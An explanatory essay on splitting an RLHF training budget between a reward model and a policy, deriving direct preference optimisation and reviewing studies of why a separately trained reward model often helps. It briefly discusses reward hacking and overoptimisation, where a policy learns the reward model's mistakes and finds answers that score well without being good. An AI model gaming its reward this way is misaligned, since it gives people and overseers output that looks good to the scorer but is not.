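# Dividing a training budget between a reward model and a policy, and whether the reward model becomes redundant at scale

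## What is being divided, and what would it mean for the reward model to be redundant?

A language model is a program that reads text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers first pretrain it on an enormous body of text. The pretrained model can continue almost any document, but it is not especially good at doing what a user asks. In much of the later training, people or other AI systems therefore compare answers, and developers use the comparisons to make the better kind of answer more likely. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then use the scores to train a policy, which writes them.

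The reward model and the policy share one training budget. A developer with more to spend can collect more comparisons, use a larger reward model, or train the policy more. The first question is how to divide labels and compute between the two as the budget grows. The second is when the reward model becomes redundant, meaning that it adds no information the base model doesn't already contain.

### From a news story to a trained policy

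A base model is given a news story to summarise in two sentences. In the story, a city council votes seven to four to close a bridge for eighteen months, with a detour from May. The base model is the language model before the training in question, usually after pretraining or a first round of fine-tuning on examples. It picks its tokens at random according to their probabilities, so it can write a different summary each time. One summary gives the vote, the length of the closure and the detour, while another covers only the bridge's history. A person who has read the story marks the first as better, and that mark is called a comparison.

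Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) applied this procedure to Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, then tested the trained models on news articles. They collected 64,832 comparisons. People preferred the summaries from their policy with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the summaries the posters had written themselves 61% of the time. A model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate those human summaries reached 43%. At 6.7 billion parameters, longer summaries explained about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training. On news articles, the 6.7-billion-parameter policy did almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries.

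The reward model starts as a copy of the base model. The developers replace its last layer, which produces next-token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number, the score of a summary given its story. To train it they assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, in which the chance that a judge prefers one answer depends only on the difference between two scores. The training loss is

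$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Here $x$ is the story, $y_w$ is the summary that the judge preferred, and $y_l$ is the other one. $D$ is the set of comparisons, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over that set, and $r_\theta$ is the score from a reward model with parameters $\theta$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives a score of 1.5 to the summary that includes the vote and 0.5 to the one about the bridge's history. The predicted chance that a person prefers the summary with the vote is 73%, and the loss on this pair is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the chance would be 27% and the loss 1.31, so training to reduce the loss raises the preferred summary's score relative to the other's. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025),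 in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, point out that this training method is ordinary logistic regression, the textbook method for two-way classification.

This loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score does not change it. Stiennon and colleagues therefore shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. The labels are also noisy. In that study, labellers agreed with one another on 72% of the training comparisons, so even a perfect reward model could not predict every label.

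The policy is another copy of the base model. It receives a story and writes a summary, which is a rollout; the reward model scores it; and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring summaries become more likely. No person takes part in this loop. The policy maximises

$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

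where $\pi_\phi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\phi$, writes summary $y$ for story $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the model it started from. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, in units called nats. The number $\beta$ sets the price of each nat. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for charging it: the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the summaries close to those on which the reward model learned to judge.

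If the policy could take any shape at all, the maximum would be

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Training reweights the starting model's outputs according to the reward model's scores. At $\beta = 1$, one extra point of score multiplies a summary's odds against a rival by 2.7. At $\beta = 0.05$, the value in Stiennon and colleagues' main runs, the same point would multiply them by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. A policy trained under such a light penalty learns the reward model's mistakes along with what it gets right. The reward model's score is only a proxy for the gold reward, the final standard an experiment uses to judge answers, which comes from people or from a large fixed model that stands in for them. Past some point, a higher proxy reward goes with a lower gold reward, which is called overoptimisation.

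### Two ways to spend effort against a reward model

Reinforcement learning changes the policy's parameters. A simpler procedure, best-of-N, leaves them alone: sample N summaries of the bridge story, score them all and keep the highest. The divergence from the starting model has a formula,

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

which gives 1.2 nats for N = 8 and 5.2 for N = 512. Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7-billion policy ended 14 nats from its start after reinforcement learning. By the formula, best-of-N would need about 3.3 million samples per story to go equally far. (Distance is not quality, and two methods can put the same number of nats to different use.)

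Best-of-N adds compute to every answer, whereas reinforcement learning adds it during training. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework that simulates human feedback with language models, best-of-N worked best with N at around 16, which in principle multiplies the compute for every answer by 16. Reinforcement learning with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, which Stiennon and colleagues also used) reached its peak there in under two hours on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors, and did not increase the compute needed per answer. If a training run takes compute $T$ and a single answer takes $c$, best-of-16 uses less compute in total for fewer than about $T/15c$ answers, leaving aside scoring. A budget that covers only training omits the extra compute best-of-N uses, so any comparison of the two has to fix how many answers the system will give.

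### What the budget pays for

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, for which OpenAI extended the procedure from summaries to general instructions. Its figures give rough sizes for most of the six costs.

- Demonstrations are answers that people write for the model to imitate before any comparison takes place. InstructGPT had about 13,000 prompts of this kind.
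- Comparisons came from about 33,000 prompts. Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.
- Training the reward model takes compute in proportion to its size and to the number of answers it reads.
- Running the reward model costs a pass through the network for every rollout that it scores.
- Generating rollouts means running the policy token by token, here on about 31,000 prompts that needed no labels.
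- Updating the policy costs more per token than running it, and PPO also maintains a value network, which predicts the reward to come. Stiennon and colleagues made theirs as large as the policy.

Training the reward model took by far the least compute. OpenAI reports 60 petaflop/s-days for the reinforcement-learning version of its 175-billion-parameter model, 4.9 for training on demonstrations and 3,640 for the original pretraining. (A petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations a second for a day.) *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that training the reward model, which had only 6 billion parameters, took $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ operations, or about 0.03 petaflop/s-days. That estimate counts one full-length text per prompt, although each prompt came with several answers. Nine times that estimate is still less than half a percent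 of the policy's 60 petaflop/s-days.

Once the reward model exists, what matters is the cost of running it. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, write the compute of the reinforcement-learning stage as a sum of three terms, for generating rollouts, updating the policy and evaluating rewards. The reward term is negligible when a simple rule checks the answer and takes a visible part of the total when a 7-billion-parameter reward model does. Their sum leaves out labels and the training of the reward model, which is reasonable for a question about one stage. A budget for the whole pipeline, in money, would read

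$$B = p_d n_d + p_c n_c + p_F\,(F_{\text{train}} + F_{\text{score}} + F_{\text{roll}} + F_{\text{update}}),$$

with $n_d$ demonstrations at price $p_d$, $n_c$ comparisons at price $p_c$, and $p_F$ the price of one arithmetic operation. The four $F$ terms count the operations that go into training the reward model, scoring with it, generating rollouts and updating the policy. The reward model's share is then $p_c n_c + p_F(F_{\text{train}} + F_{\text{score}})$ divided by $B$.

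Labels and compute are different resources, though the formula puts a price on both. Stiennon and colleagues spent thousands of labeller hours on comparisons and about 320 GPU-days, or 7,680 GPU-hours, on reinforcement learning for their larger policy. Which was more expensive depends on the labellers' wage and the GPU rental price, which do not rise and fall together. Labels and compute also cannot freely replace each other. Comparisons can show whether readers care about the detour in the bridge story, which more rollouts cannot do, but the policy still needs rollouts to practise writing.

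Spending on labels and spending on compute can be exchanged to a limited extent. Because a human preference label often costs much more than another completion, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, propose generating a large pool of answers and paying for labels only on the most informative pairs. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) notes that good demonstrations typically cost more than preference labels, with a ratio of roughly one to two when a frontier model produces the data. If an AI system does the comparing, labelling becomes a compute expense and the whole budget can be measured in compute, but the labels then depend on that system's judgement.

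A curve giving the best split at each total budget would answer the question of how to divide it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives such a curve for a related split, between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The paper fitted a joint law to training runs, then used it to search 400 candidate splits at each of 260 budgets from $10^{17}$ to $10^{21}$ operations. The best share for reinforcement learning rose with the total budget. The curve is an extrapolation from the fitted law, since nobody trained the hypothetical models in the search. No published law of this kind covers the whole division between reward model and policy, including labels.

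### The marginal value of the reward model

Whether the reward model is worth having is a question about two pipelines of equal cost. Write $G(p)$ for the gold reward of the model that pipeline $p$ produces. The marginal value of the reward model at budget $B$ is

$$V(B) = \max_{p \,\in\, \text{with}} G(p) \;-\; \max_{p \,\in\, \text{without}} G(p),$$

where every pipeline costs $B$ in total, those in the "with" set train a reward model, and those in the "without" set do not. "Marginal" refers here to having a reward model at all, and not to the last dollar that goes into it.

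The equal-cost condition matters because a developer who skips the reward model can spend the savings on demonstrations, a larger policy, or direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy directly on the preference comparisons. An experiment that removes the reward model without spending the savings elsewhere overstates the reward model's value.

$V(B)$ also cannot be far below zero, because a developer can meet the definition by spending almost none of the budget on a tiny reward model and then ignoring it. If an experiment finds that the pipeline with a reward model does much worse than the one without, the experimenters have not found the best pipeline with a reward model. The reward model becomes redundant if $V(B)$ falls to about zero and stays there as the budget and the base model grow. Most published studies compare one recipe with another, so they provide evidence about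 $V$ but do not measure it.

### Three claims behind one word

People who call reward models redundant may have any of three different things in mind.

In the mildest sense, redundancy means that nobody needs a separate network. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer's report on its model series, drops the conventional scalar reward model for tasks that are hard to verify. The policy itself judges its answers against written criteria, and reinforcement learning trains its judging and writing together. DeepSeek says that a minimal set of human annotations was enough. This approach removes the second set of parameters, but it still requires human annotations and training on them.

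A stronger claim is that nobody needs to train a model on judgements, because a language model can already act as a judge when prompted. For summaries, the prompt in *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) tells this prompted judge to choose which of two "does a better job of summarizing the most important points" and spells out coverage, accuracy and coherence. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) tested a prompted judge as a source of reward on summarisation and other tasks. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an off-the-shelf model produces comparisons and a reward model learns from them. Results were better in the direct form, where the off-the-shelf model scores the rollouts itself. A reward model trained on a judge's verdicts therefore added nothing to the judge, but this doesn't show what one trained on human comparisons would add. A judge larger than the reward model it replaces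 also needs more compute to score each rollout.

The policy can also act as its own judge, with no separate reward network. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the model voting on open-ended answers to provide feedback for its own training. Using six votes raised its average on RewardBench, a test of picking the better answer, from 87.0 to 89.6. But a finished model may have learned to judge from earlier preference training, in which case the preference judgements were still needed and are only missing from the current budget. The purest version of the redundancy claim concerns a model that has had only next-token training. In their survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) report a proof that such a model's outputs already contain a reward, assuming its training text consists of near-optimal demonstrations.

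The most radical claim is that training needs no learned judgement, because a program can compute the reward by running unit tests or matching the final number against a known answer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an earlier reasoning model from the same company, was trained this way. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the histories of research projects, quotes DeepSeek's reason for avoiding a neural reward model, which is that it "may suffer from reward hacking", meaning that the policy finds answers that score well without being good. No such program exists for the bridge story. The nearest thing is ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from imitation-trained models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries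 from the policy trained with human feedback.

| Arrangement | Separate judging network | Training on judgements | Learned judgement at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model of Stiennon and colleagues | yes | yes | yes |
| Policy as judge in *DeepSeek-V4* | no | yes | yes |
| Direct form in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* | yes, off the shelf | no | yes |
| Rule-based rewards of DeepSeek-R1-Zero | no | no | no |

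A pipeline can train on judgements without a separate network, or have a separate network without training on judgements. The marginal value defined above concerns training a scorer, wherever its parameters are. DeepSeek-V4's pipeline therefore counts as having a reward model, while direct preference optimisation does not, because it trains only the policy.

A reward model can also be useless because it is bad, in which case the remedy is to improve or replace it rather than remove it. *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* (2024) found that PPO with an 8-billion-parameter reward model produced significantly worse summaries than direct preference optimisation on feedback from a 70-billion-parameter model. The likely explanation, according to the paper, is that the small reward model could not assess summaries accurately. If this is right, the pipeline needed more investment in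 its reward model, or a different one. DeepSeek's worry about reward hacking also concerns a bad reward model, one that the policy can fool. A reward model that could not be fooled might still have been worth training.

In principle, an experiment can distinguish the two cases by training the policy again with the gold reward in place of the reward model. If the resulting policy beats the best pipeline without a reward model, a better reward model could have helped, though training one might take more than the budget allows. If it doesn't, no reward model would have helped under that training method.

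Where $V(B)$ is zero, the reward model is redundant, and a developer loses nothing by giving it no share of the budget. But a small share does not imply that the reward model is redundant. InstructGPT's reward model took a tiny fraction of the training compute, and the reinforcement-learning stage could not have run without it. A share that shrinks as budgets grow may only mean that the reward model needs little compute.

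## Why train a reward model when the same comparisons could train the policy directly?

A reward model gets its information about people's preferences from the base model it started as and from the comparisons. A developer could skip the reward model and train the policy from the same base model on the same comparisons. Swamy and colleagues point out that adding a reward model can lose information about those preferences but can't add any. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, which states that nothing computed from a dataset can contain more information about the dataset's source than the dataset itself. The policy's rollouts add none either, since no person judges them. Yet in comparisons by academic, industrial and open-source groups, training a reward model first has repeatedly beaten training the policy directly.

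Under some assumptions, training the policy directly on the comparisons has exactly the same solution as training a reward model first and then training the policy against it. This makes it more puzzling that anyone trains a reward model.

### Deriving direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in 2023, and Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, restate its main steps. The derivation starts from the best possible policy under the usual KL-penalised objective, which reweights the starting model's outputs by $e^{r/\beta}$. With the constant of proportionality written out, that policy is

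$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

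Substituting this expression for $r$ into the objective gives $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ for any policy $\pi$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, since there are far too many possible answers. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. Substituting the difference into the reward model's training loss gives the DPO loss:

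$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

This is the same logistic regression as before, except that the score now comes from the policy's probabilities. The quantity $\beta\log(\pi_\phi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is an implicit reward model. Training requires no rollouts or separate reward model.

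In the bridge example, the reward model scored the summary with the vote one point higher than the summary about the bridge's history. To give the same one-point gap in an implicit reward model at $\beta = 0.1$, the policy must multiply the odds of the good summary against the bad one by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The loss depends only on those odds, so training can also reduce it by making both summaries less likely, as long as the bad one's probability falls by a larger factor.

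### When both routes reach the same policy

Swamy and colleagues prove that training through a reward model and training the policy directly give the same policy when the reward model and the policy can express the same set of scoring functions. (A policy's score for an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens.) Fitting the reward model and fitting the policy directly are then the same minimisation over the same set, so the best reward model gives every answer the log-probability that the best directly trained policy gives it. Reinforcement learning then finds the policy closest to the distribution proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward. That distribution is the directly trained policy, so reinforcement learning returns it unchanged.

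That version of the theorem leaves out the starting model and rewards randomness instead. A second version includes the starting model and gives DPO's solution if the policy's network can represent the ideal solution to the DPO loss. Both versions assume perfect optimisation.

Neither version requires a large dataset, or one that covers every kind of answer. But if no comparison bears on some kind of answer, many scoring functions fit the data equally well, and two training procedures with the same set of solutions can end at different ones. For either route to reach the policy that people's preferences call for, rather than merely the same policy as the other route, the comparisons must be numerous and varied enough to determine the true reward. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that under those conditions, with unlimited data,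 both routes do as well as the ideal policy.

This is the clearest theoretical argument that the reward model is redundant. Its assumption that the two networks match is close to practice, since both usually start from the same base model. If the theorem described real training, such a reward model would at best add nothing, and the compute spent on it would be wasted.

### A controlled test of the theorem

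Swamy and colleagues ran an experiment close to the theorem's assumptions. They used the Reddit summarisation data of Stiennon and colleagues, with about 93,000 training comparisons, and open Pythia models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. For the direct route, they ran DPO on the comparisons. For the two-step route, they trained a reward model from the same checkpoint on the same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy, and ranked them with the reward model. They then paired the top and bottom summaries for each post and ran DPO on these pairs with the same settings, a method they call online DPO. GPT-4o judged the resulting policies on 600 held-out posts.

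Online DPO's win rate was higher by roughly 10 to 12 percentage points at every number of comparisons tested. With 600 posts, the standard error of a win rate is about 2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The reward model could also improve a policy that DPO had already trained on the same comparisons, without any new human labels.

The experiment holds labels equal but not compute. The two-step runs used additional compute to train the reward model, sample 25 summaries per post and score them. One control partly accounts for this by running a second pass of ordinary DPO over the comparisons, which did not match one pass of DPO followed by a pass of online DPO. Still, the experiment measures the reward model's value at a fixed number of labels, which is not quite $V(B)$.

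### Explanations that did not hold up

Swamy and colleagues then considered existing explanations. Tang and colleagues concluded in 2024 that feedback on the policy's own answers is more useful than feedback on answers from other sources. But here the feedback came from a reward model trained only on the old comparisons, so it is unclear how it could help. In principle, one could even compute the best policy for a given reward model without sampling from the policy.

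The gap does not seem to come entirely from direct methods failing to keep the policy close to its starting point. Earlier researchers added an explicit KL penalty to DPO, and this did not completely close the gap. The gap also remained in the summarisation experiment, where both arms used the same form of regularisation.

Another possibility is that the new pairs make optimisation easier without adding information, just as filling in more squares makes a sudoku easier. If so, more such pairs should help more. Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of pairs for online DPO by adding posts from another part of the dataset, but the win rate barely changed.

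Reward models might also make better use of varied data, and the original comparisons came from many policies. In a test of this explanation on a narrow dataset, one policy wrote all the summaries and GPT-4o chose the winners. The reward model still improved the DPO-trained policy.

The last rival explanation is that reward models cope better with unfamiliar answers. They did in best-of-N selection, where they beat implicit reward models, and the implicit reward models trained with DPO did worst. But the order was the same on held-out comparisons of the familiar kind, so unfamiliarity cannot be the root cause. The reward models also trained at ten times DPO's learning rate, and the experiment does not separate the effect of learning rate from that of model type. Swamy and colleagues claim only that none of these factors is a complete explanation, not that they have ruled any of them out.

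### Recognising a good answer and producing one

Their preferred explanation starts from the generation–verification gap, which is how much easier it is to recognise a good answer than to produce one. Checking a summary of the bridge story means looking for the vote, the length of the closure and the detour, while writing one means choosing every token so that the summary is short, accurate and complete.

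Swamy and colleagues give the example of a maze. A reward model can learn what counts as success from some routes that reach the exit without going through a wall, each preferred to anything else. Learning the best policy directly requires enough data to determine which way to turn in every cell.

Shi and colleagues write down the extra burden on a language model. The ideal policy chooses its next token according to

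$$\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\,\exp\!\left(\frac{q^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\beta}\right),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. At the last token, $q^*$ is just the reward. Before that, it is

$$q^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) = \beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\exp\!\left(\frac{q^*(s\mid x,y_{\le t})}{\beta}\right),$$

where $s$ is the next token after $y_t$. This is a kind of average over the rewards still within reach, weighted by how likely the starting model is to get there. The reward model has to score a finished summary, whereas a policy that learns directly from comparisons has to work out, halfway through a sentence, how the summary is likely to turn out. That depends on the starting model's habits as well as on what readers like.

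Swamy and colleagues propose that the reward model is easy to learn because it is simple, and that reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that are best for some simple reward. Direct training searches among all policies. They prove that direct training restricted to the smaller set would give the same policy as the two-step route, if reinforcement learning finds its optimum without loss and the restricted policy's implicit reward is also one of the simple rewards. Nobody knows how to impose this restriction except by training a reward model first.

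If the reward model and the policy use the same network architecture, there are as many possible reward models as possible policies, so the textbook estimate of how many examples each needs is the same. The proposal therefore also assumes that large neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when they could express both. There is a fair amount of evidence for this in other settings, but no agreed explanation.

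If the proposal is right, online DPO should lose its advantage when there is no generation–verification gap. Swamy and colleagues tested this by removing the gap in two ways.

One test used two-word summaries, which require almost no planning, with GPT-4o writing and ranking the training pairs. On 6,000 test posts, online DPO improved on offline DPO by about 1 point at most. The change of labeller can't explain why the gap was so small, because the gap had persisted with GPT-4o's labels when the summaries were of normal length.

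The other experiment kept full-length summaries but used ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE that accounts for word order, as the gold reward. Computing this score requires the reference summary, and a model that has the reference can simply copy it. Online DPO did not improve the score, although a second pass of ordinary DPO raised it slightly, so there was still room to improve. This test is weaker than the one with two-word summaries, because online DPO would also have failed if the reward model had not learned ROUGE-L, whatever the size of the gap.

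### Verifying without being able to generate

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove that a need to learn to write as well as judge does not explain why implicit reward models are worse judges.

A model can rank answers perfectly by its implicit reward and still rarely produce a right one. Suppose a starting model rarely succeeds at a task with right and wrong answers. If we multiply the probability of every right answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, leave the wrong ones alone, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one, the implicit reward of every right answer is exactly $\delta$ above that of every wrong answer. The new model therefore ranks every right answer above every wrong one, but its chance of producing a right answer has grown by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = \beta$, a model that succeeded once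 in a million tries now succeeds about 2.7 times in a million.

Razin and colleagues then tried this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but computer scientists generally believe that finding one is hard. The researchers trained reward models and implicit reward models from Pythia-1B to tell valid cycles from invalid ones. On new graphs, the reward models were right 98.0% of the time and the implicit reward models 99.3%. When used to generate cycles, the implicit reward models never produced a valid one, even for the training graphs.

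Their own explanation for why implicit reward models usually judge worse has to do with wording. Suppose that the network's internal representation of a text is fixed and only the last layer learns. After one training step on a pair $(y_w, y_l)$, the reward model's score for some other answer $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ changes by

$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y) = \eta\, g\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y_w}-h_{x,y_l}\big\rangle,$$

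where $h$ is the representation of a prompt and answer together, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is a positive number. The score goes up if the new answer's representation is more like the preferred answer's than the rejected one's. Since representations tend to capture meaning, a paraphrase of a good answer benefits too.

For an implicit reward model, the corresponding formula runs over pairs of tokens. Similar contexts raise the score when the two tokens match, but can lower it when they differ, especially if either token would have fitted in the other's place. For example, training on "the bridge will close" makes "close" more likely, partly by making "shut" less likely, so the score of a summary that says the bridge will shut can fall even though it means the same thing. In a simplified case with one-token answers and fixed representations, Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit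 reward model ranks tokens absent from its training data no better than chance, while a reward model can still rank them correctly if the representations are good.

The effect was large in a small experiment that used four responses agreeing with a statement and four disagreeing. Reward models and implicit reward models were both trained to prefer agreement, and both had perfect accuracy on the original wordings. On paraphrases, the reward models remained perfect, but the implicit reward models fell to about 2%, far worse than guessing.

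On realistic data the differences are smaller and not all in the same direction. The table gives the average accuracy that Razin and colleagues report for six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. UltraFeedback contains general chat comparisons, and RewardMATH contains mathematical solutions.

| Training data | Test data | Reward model | Implicit reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
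| UltraFeedback | paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | other mathematics | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit reward models trained on chat were ten points better than reward models at judging mathematics and code. The explanation based on wording doesn't predict an advantage that large, and Razin and colleagues don't explain it.

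### What survives of the first explanation

Razin and colleagues accept that generation–verification gaps may explain why the two-step route produces better policies than DPO, but they reject the gap as an explanation of why reward models rank answers more accurately. Swamy and colleagues had treated the higher held-out accuracy of reward models as a sign that the reward is simpler to learn. Their argument loses some of its support, because sensitivity to wording explains that accuracy without assuming the reward is simpler.

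The two-word experiment is harder to explain away. If wording were the only problem, implicit reward models ought to struggle just as much with very short answers, where an unfamiliar word is half the answer, and a separate reward model should have been a real help. It was worth about a point. (The one-token theorem assumes fixed representations, so this is only suggestive.)

The Hamiltonian-cycle result also partly supports the first explanation. The perfect judge in the proof is exactly the policy that KL-penalised reinforcement learning would produce from a reward of $\delta$ for right answers and zero for wrong ones, so at that $\beta$ a perfect reward model would not help either. Getting from judging answers to generating them requires search, either by lowering $\beta$ and generating more rollouts or by sampling many answers and keeping the best. DPO's single pass over old comparisons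 includes no such search, and high accuracy on the comparisons does not guarantee that the policy can generate the answers it ranks highly.

The two-step route seems to have two advantages. Its scorer is usually more accurate on differently worded answers, and it uses that scorer to search. How much each contributes to the 10 to 12 points is unknown, because nobody has run the search with an explicit and an implicit scorer of equal accuracy.

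### Which route wins when the models are imperfect

The theorem that proves the two routes equal assumes that the networks can represent every function required. Shi and colleagues drop that assumption but still assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

| Can the reward model express the true reward? | Can the policy express the ideal policy? | Better route |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | equal |
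| yes | no | reward model |
| no | yes | DPO |
| no | no, but both have the same limits | equal |
| no | no, and one is more expressive | either, depending on the task |

Where the table lists a winner, that approach does at least as well on every task and strictly better on some. The second row is a form of the generation–verification gap. With an exactly correct reward model, reinforcement learning can find the best policy the network can represent, while DPO may arrive at a different one even when it fits the comparisons as well as it can.

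Shi and colleagues also consider online DPO, but their version labels the policy's new answers with the true preferences, whereas Swamy and colleagues used a reward model. Each round therefore needs new preference labels. These fresh labels can beat both other routes when the reward model and the policy share the same limits, but they cannot always close the gap when only the policy is too weak.

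They tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) by freezing layers to weaken either the reward model or the policy. The results matched the theory. But a small model from 2019 can't show how often each row of the table applies to current systems. It's also hard to tell from outside which row a given system falls in.

With limited data, what matters is how many numbers each route has to estimate. Nika and colleagues study rewards that are a weighted sum of $d_R$ features and policies with $d_P$ adjustable weights. With $n$ comparisons, and leaving aside the cost of the KL penalty and how well the data cover the features, the trained policy falls short of the best one by about

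$$\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}} \;\text{ with a reward model,}\qquad \frac{d_P}{\beta n} \;\text{ with DPO.}$$

DPO's error term shrinks faster as $n$ grows, so DPO does better with very many comparisons and a fixed $\beta$. But a fixed $\beta$ also limits how far the policy can move toward the best answers. The two-step route can set $\beta$ close to zero at the policy stage, but DPO cannot, because $\beta$ is in the denominator of its error. With the best choice of $\beta$, DPO's shortfall is about $\sqrt{d_P/n}$. The number of comparisons needed for a given quality then grows in proportion to $d_R$ for the two-step route and $d_P$ for DPO. If the policy has a hundred times as many relevant dimensions as the reward, DPO needs about a hundred times as many comparisons.

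Nika and colleagues add that language models usually have fewer comparisons than dimensions, and that this favours the reward model. The formulas don't really support this. Rewards in their setting lie between zero and one, so no policy can fall short by more than one, but $\sqrt{d/n}$ is above one whenever $d$ is larger than $n$.

The paper also covers the case where the true reward isn't a weighted sum of the features. If the best weighted-sum approximation is off by up to $\epsilon$, the bound for the two-step route contains an extra $2\epsilon$ that more comparisons can't remove. DPO can shrink the corresponding term by reducing $\beta$ as the data grow, as long as the policy class still contains the ideal policy.

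The reward may be simpler than the policy even when both have the same number of dimensions, because few of the reward's dimensions matter. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token answers in which only $k$ of $d$ features of the first token affect the reward. The reward model's squared error can fall to about $k\log d/n$. DPO's is at least of order $d/n$, because $q^*$ combines those $k$ features with the starting model's behavior and so depends on nearly all $d$. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $k = 10$, the second bound is about 14 times the first, ignoring constants.

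The $k\log d/n$ rate requires an estimator that directly limits how many features it uses, which generally takes a lot of computation. The practical alternative has a guarantee of only $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. The lower bound on DPO's error applies once $n$ is at least of order $d^2$, where $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ is larger than $d/n$. So the proof doesn't show that a practical reward-model estimator beats DPO. Razin and colleagues also object that the result depends on an unusual kind of reward model and a method tailored to one particular reward.

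Shi and colleagues tested this with ordinary training, so their experiment is better evidence of what happens in practice. They trained GPT-2 Large on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons of which of two answers was better or safer. The reward model ranked answers more accurately than the DPO model, and its advantage was clearest with the fewest comparisons.

### What this means for dividing a budget

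Spending part of the budget on a reward model is worthwhile when the reward is simpler than the behaviour needed to maximize it. The developer can then learn the reward from fewer comparisons and use compute on rollouts in place of the extra human comparisons that DPO would need. When answers are short, or when knowing how to score an answer is enough to know the best one, the reward model adds little, and the developer may as well spend its share of the budget on direct training.

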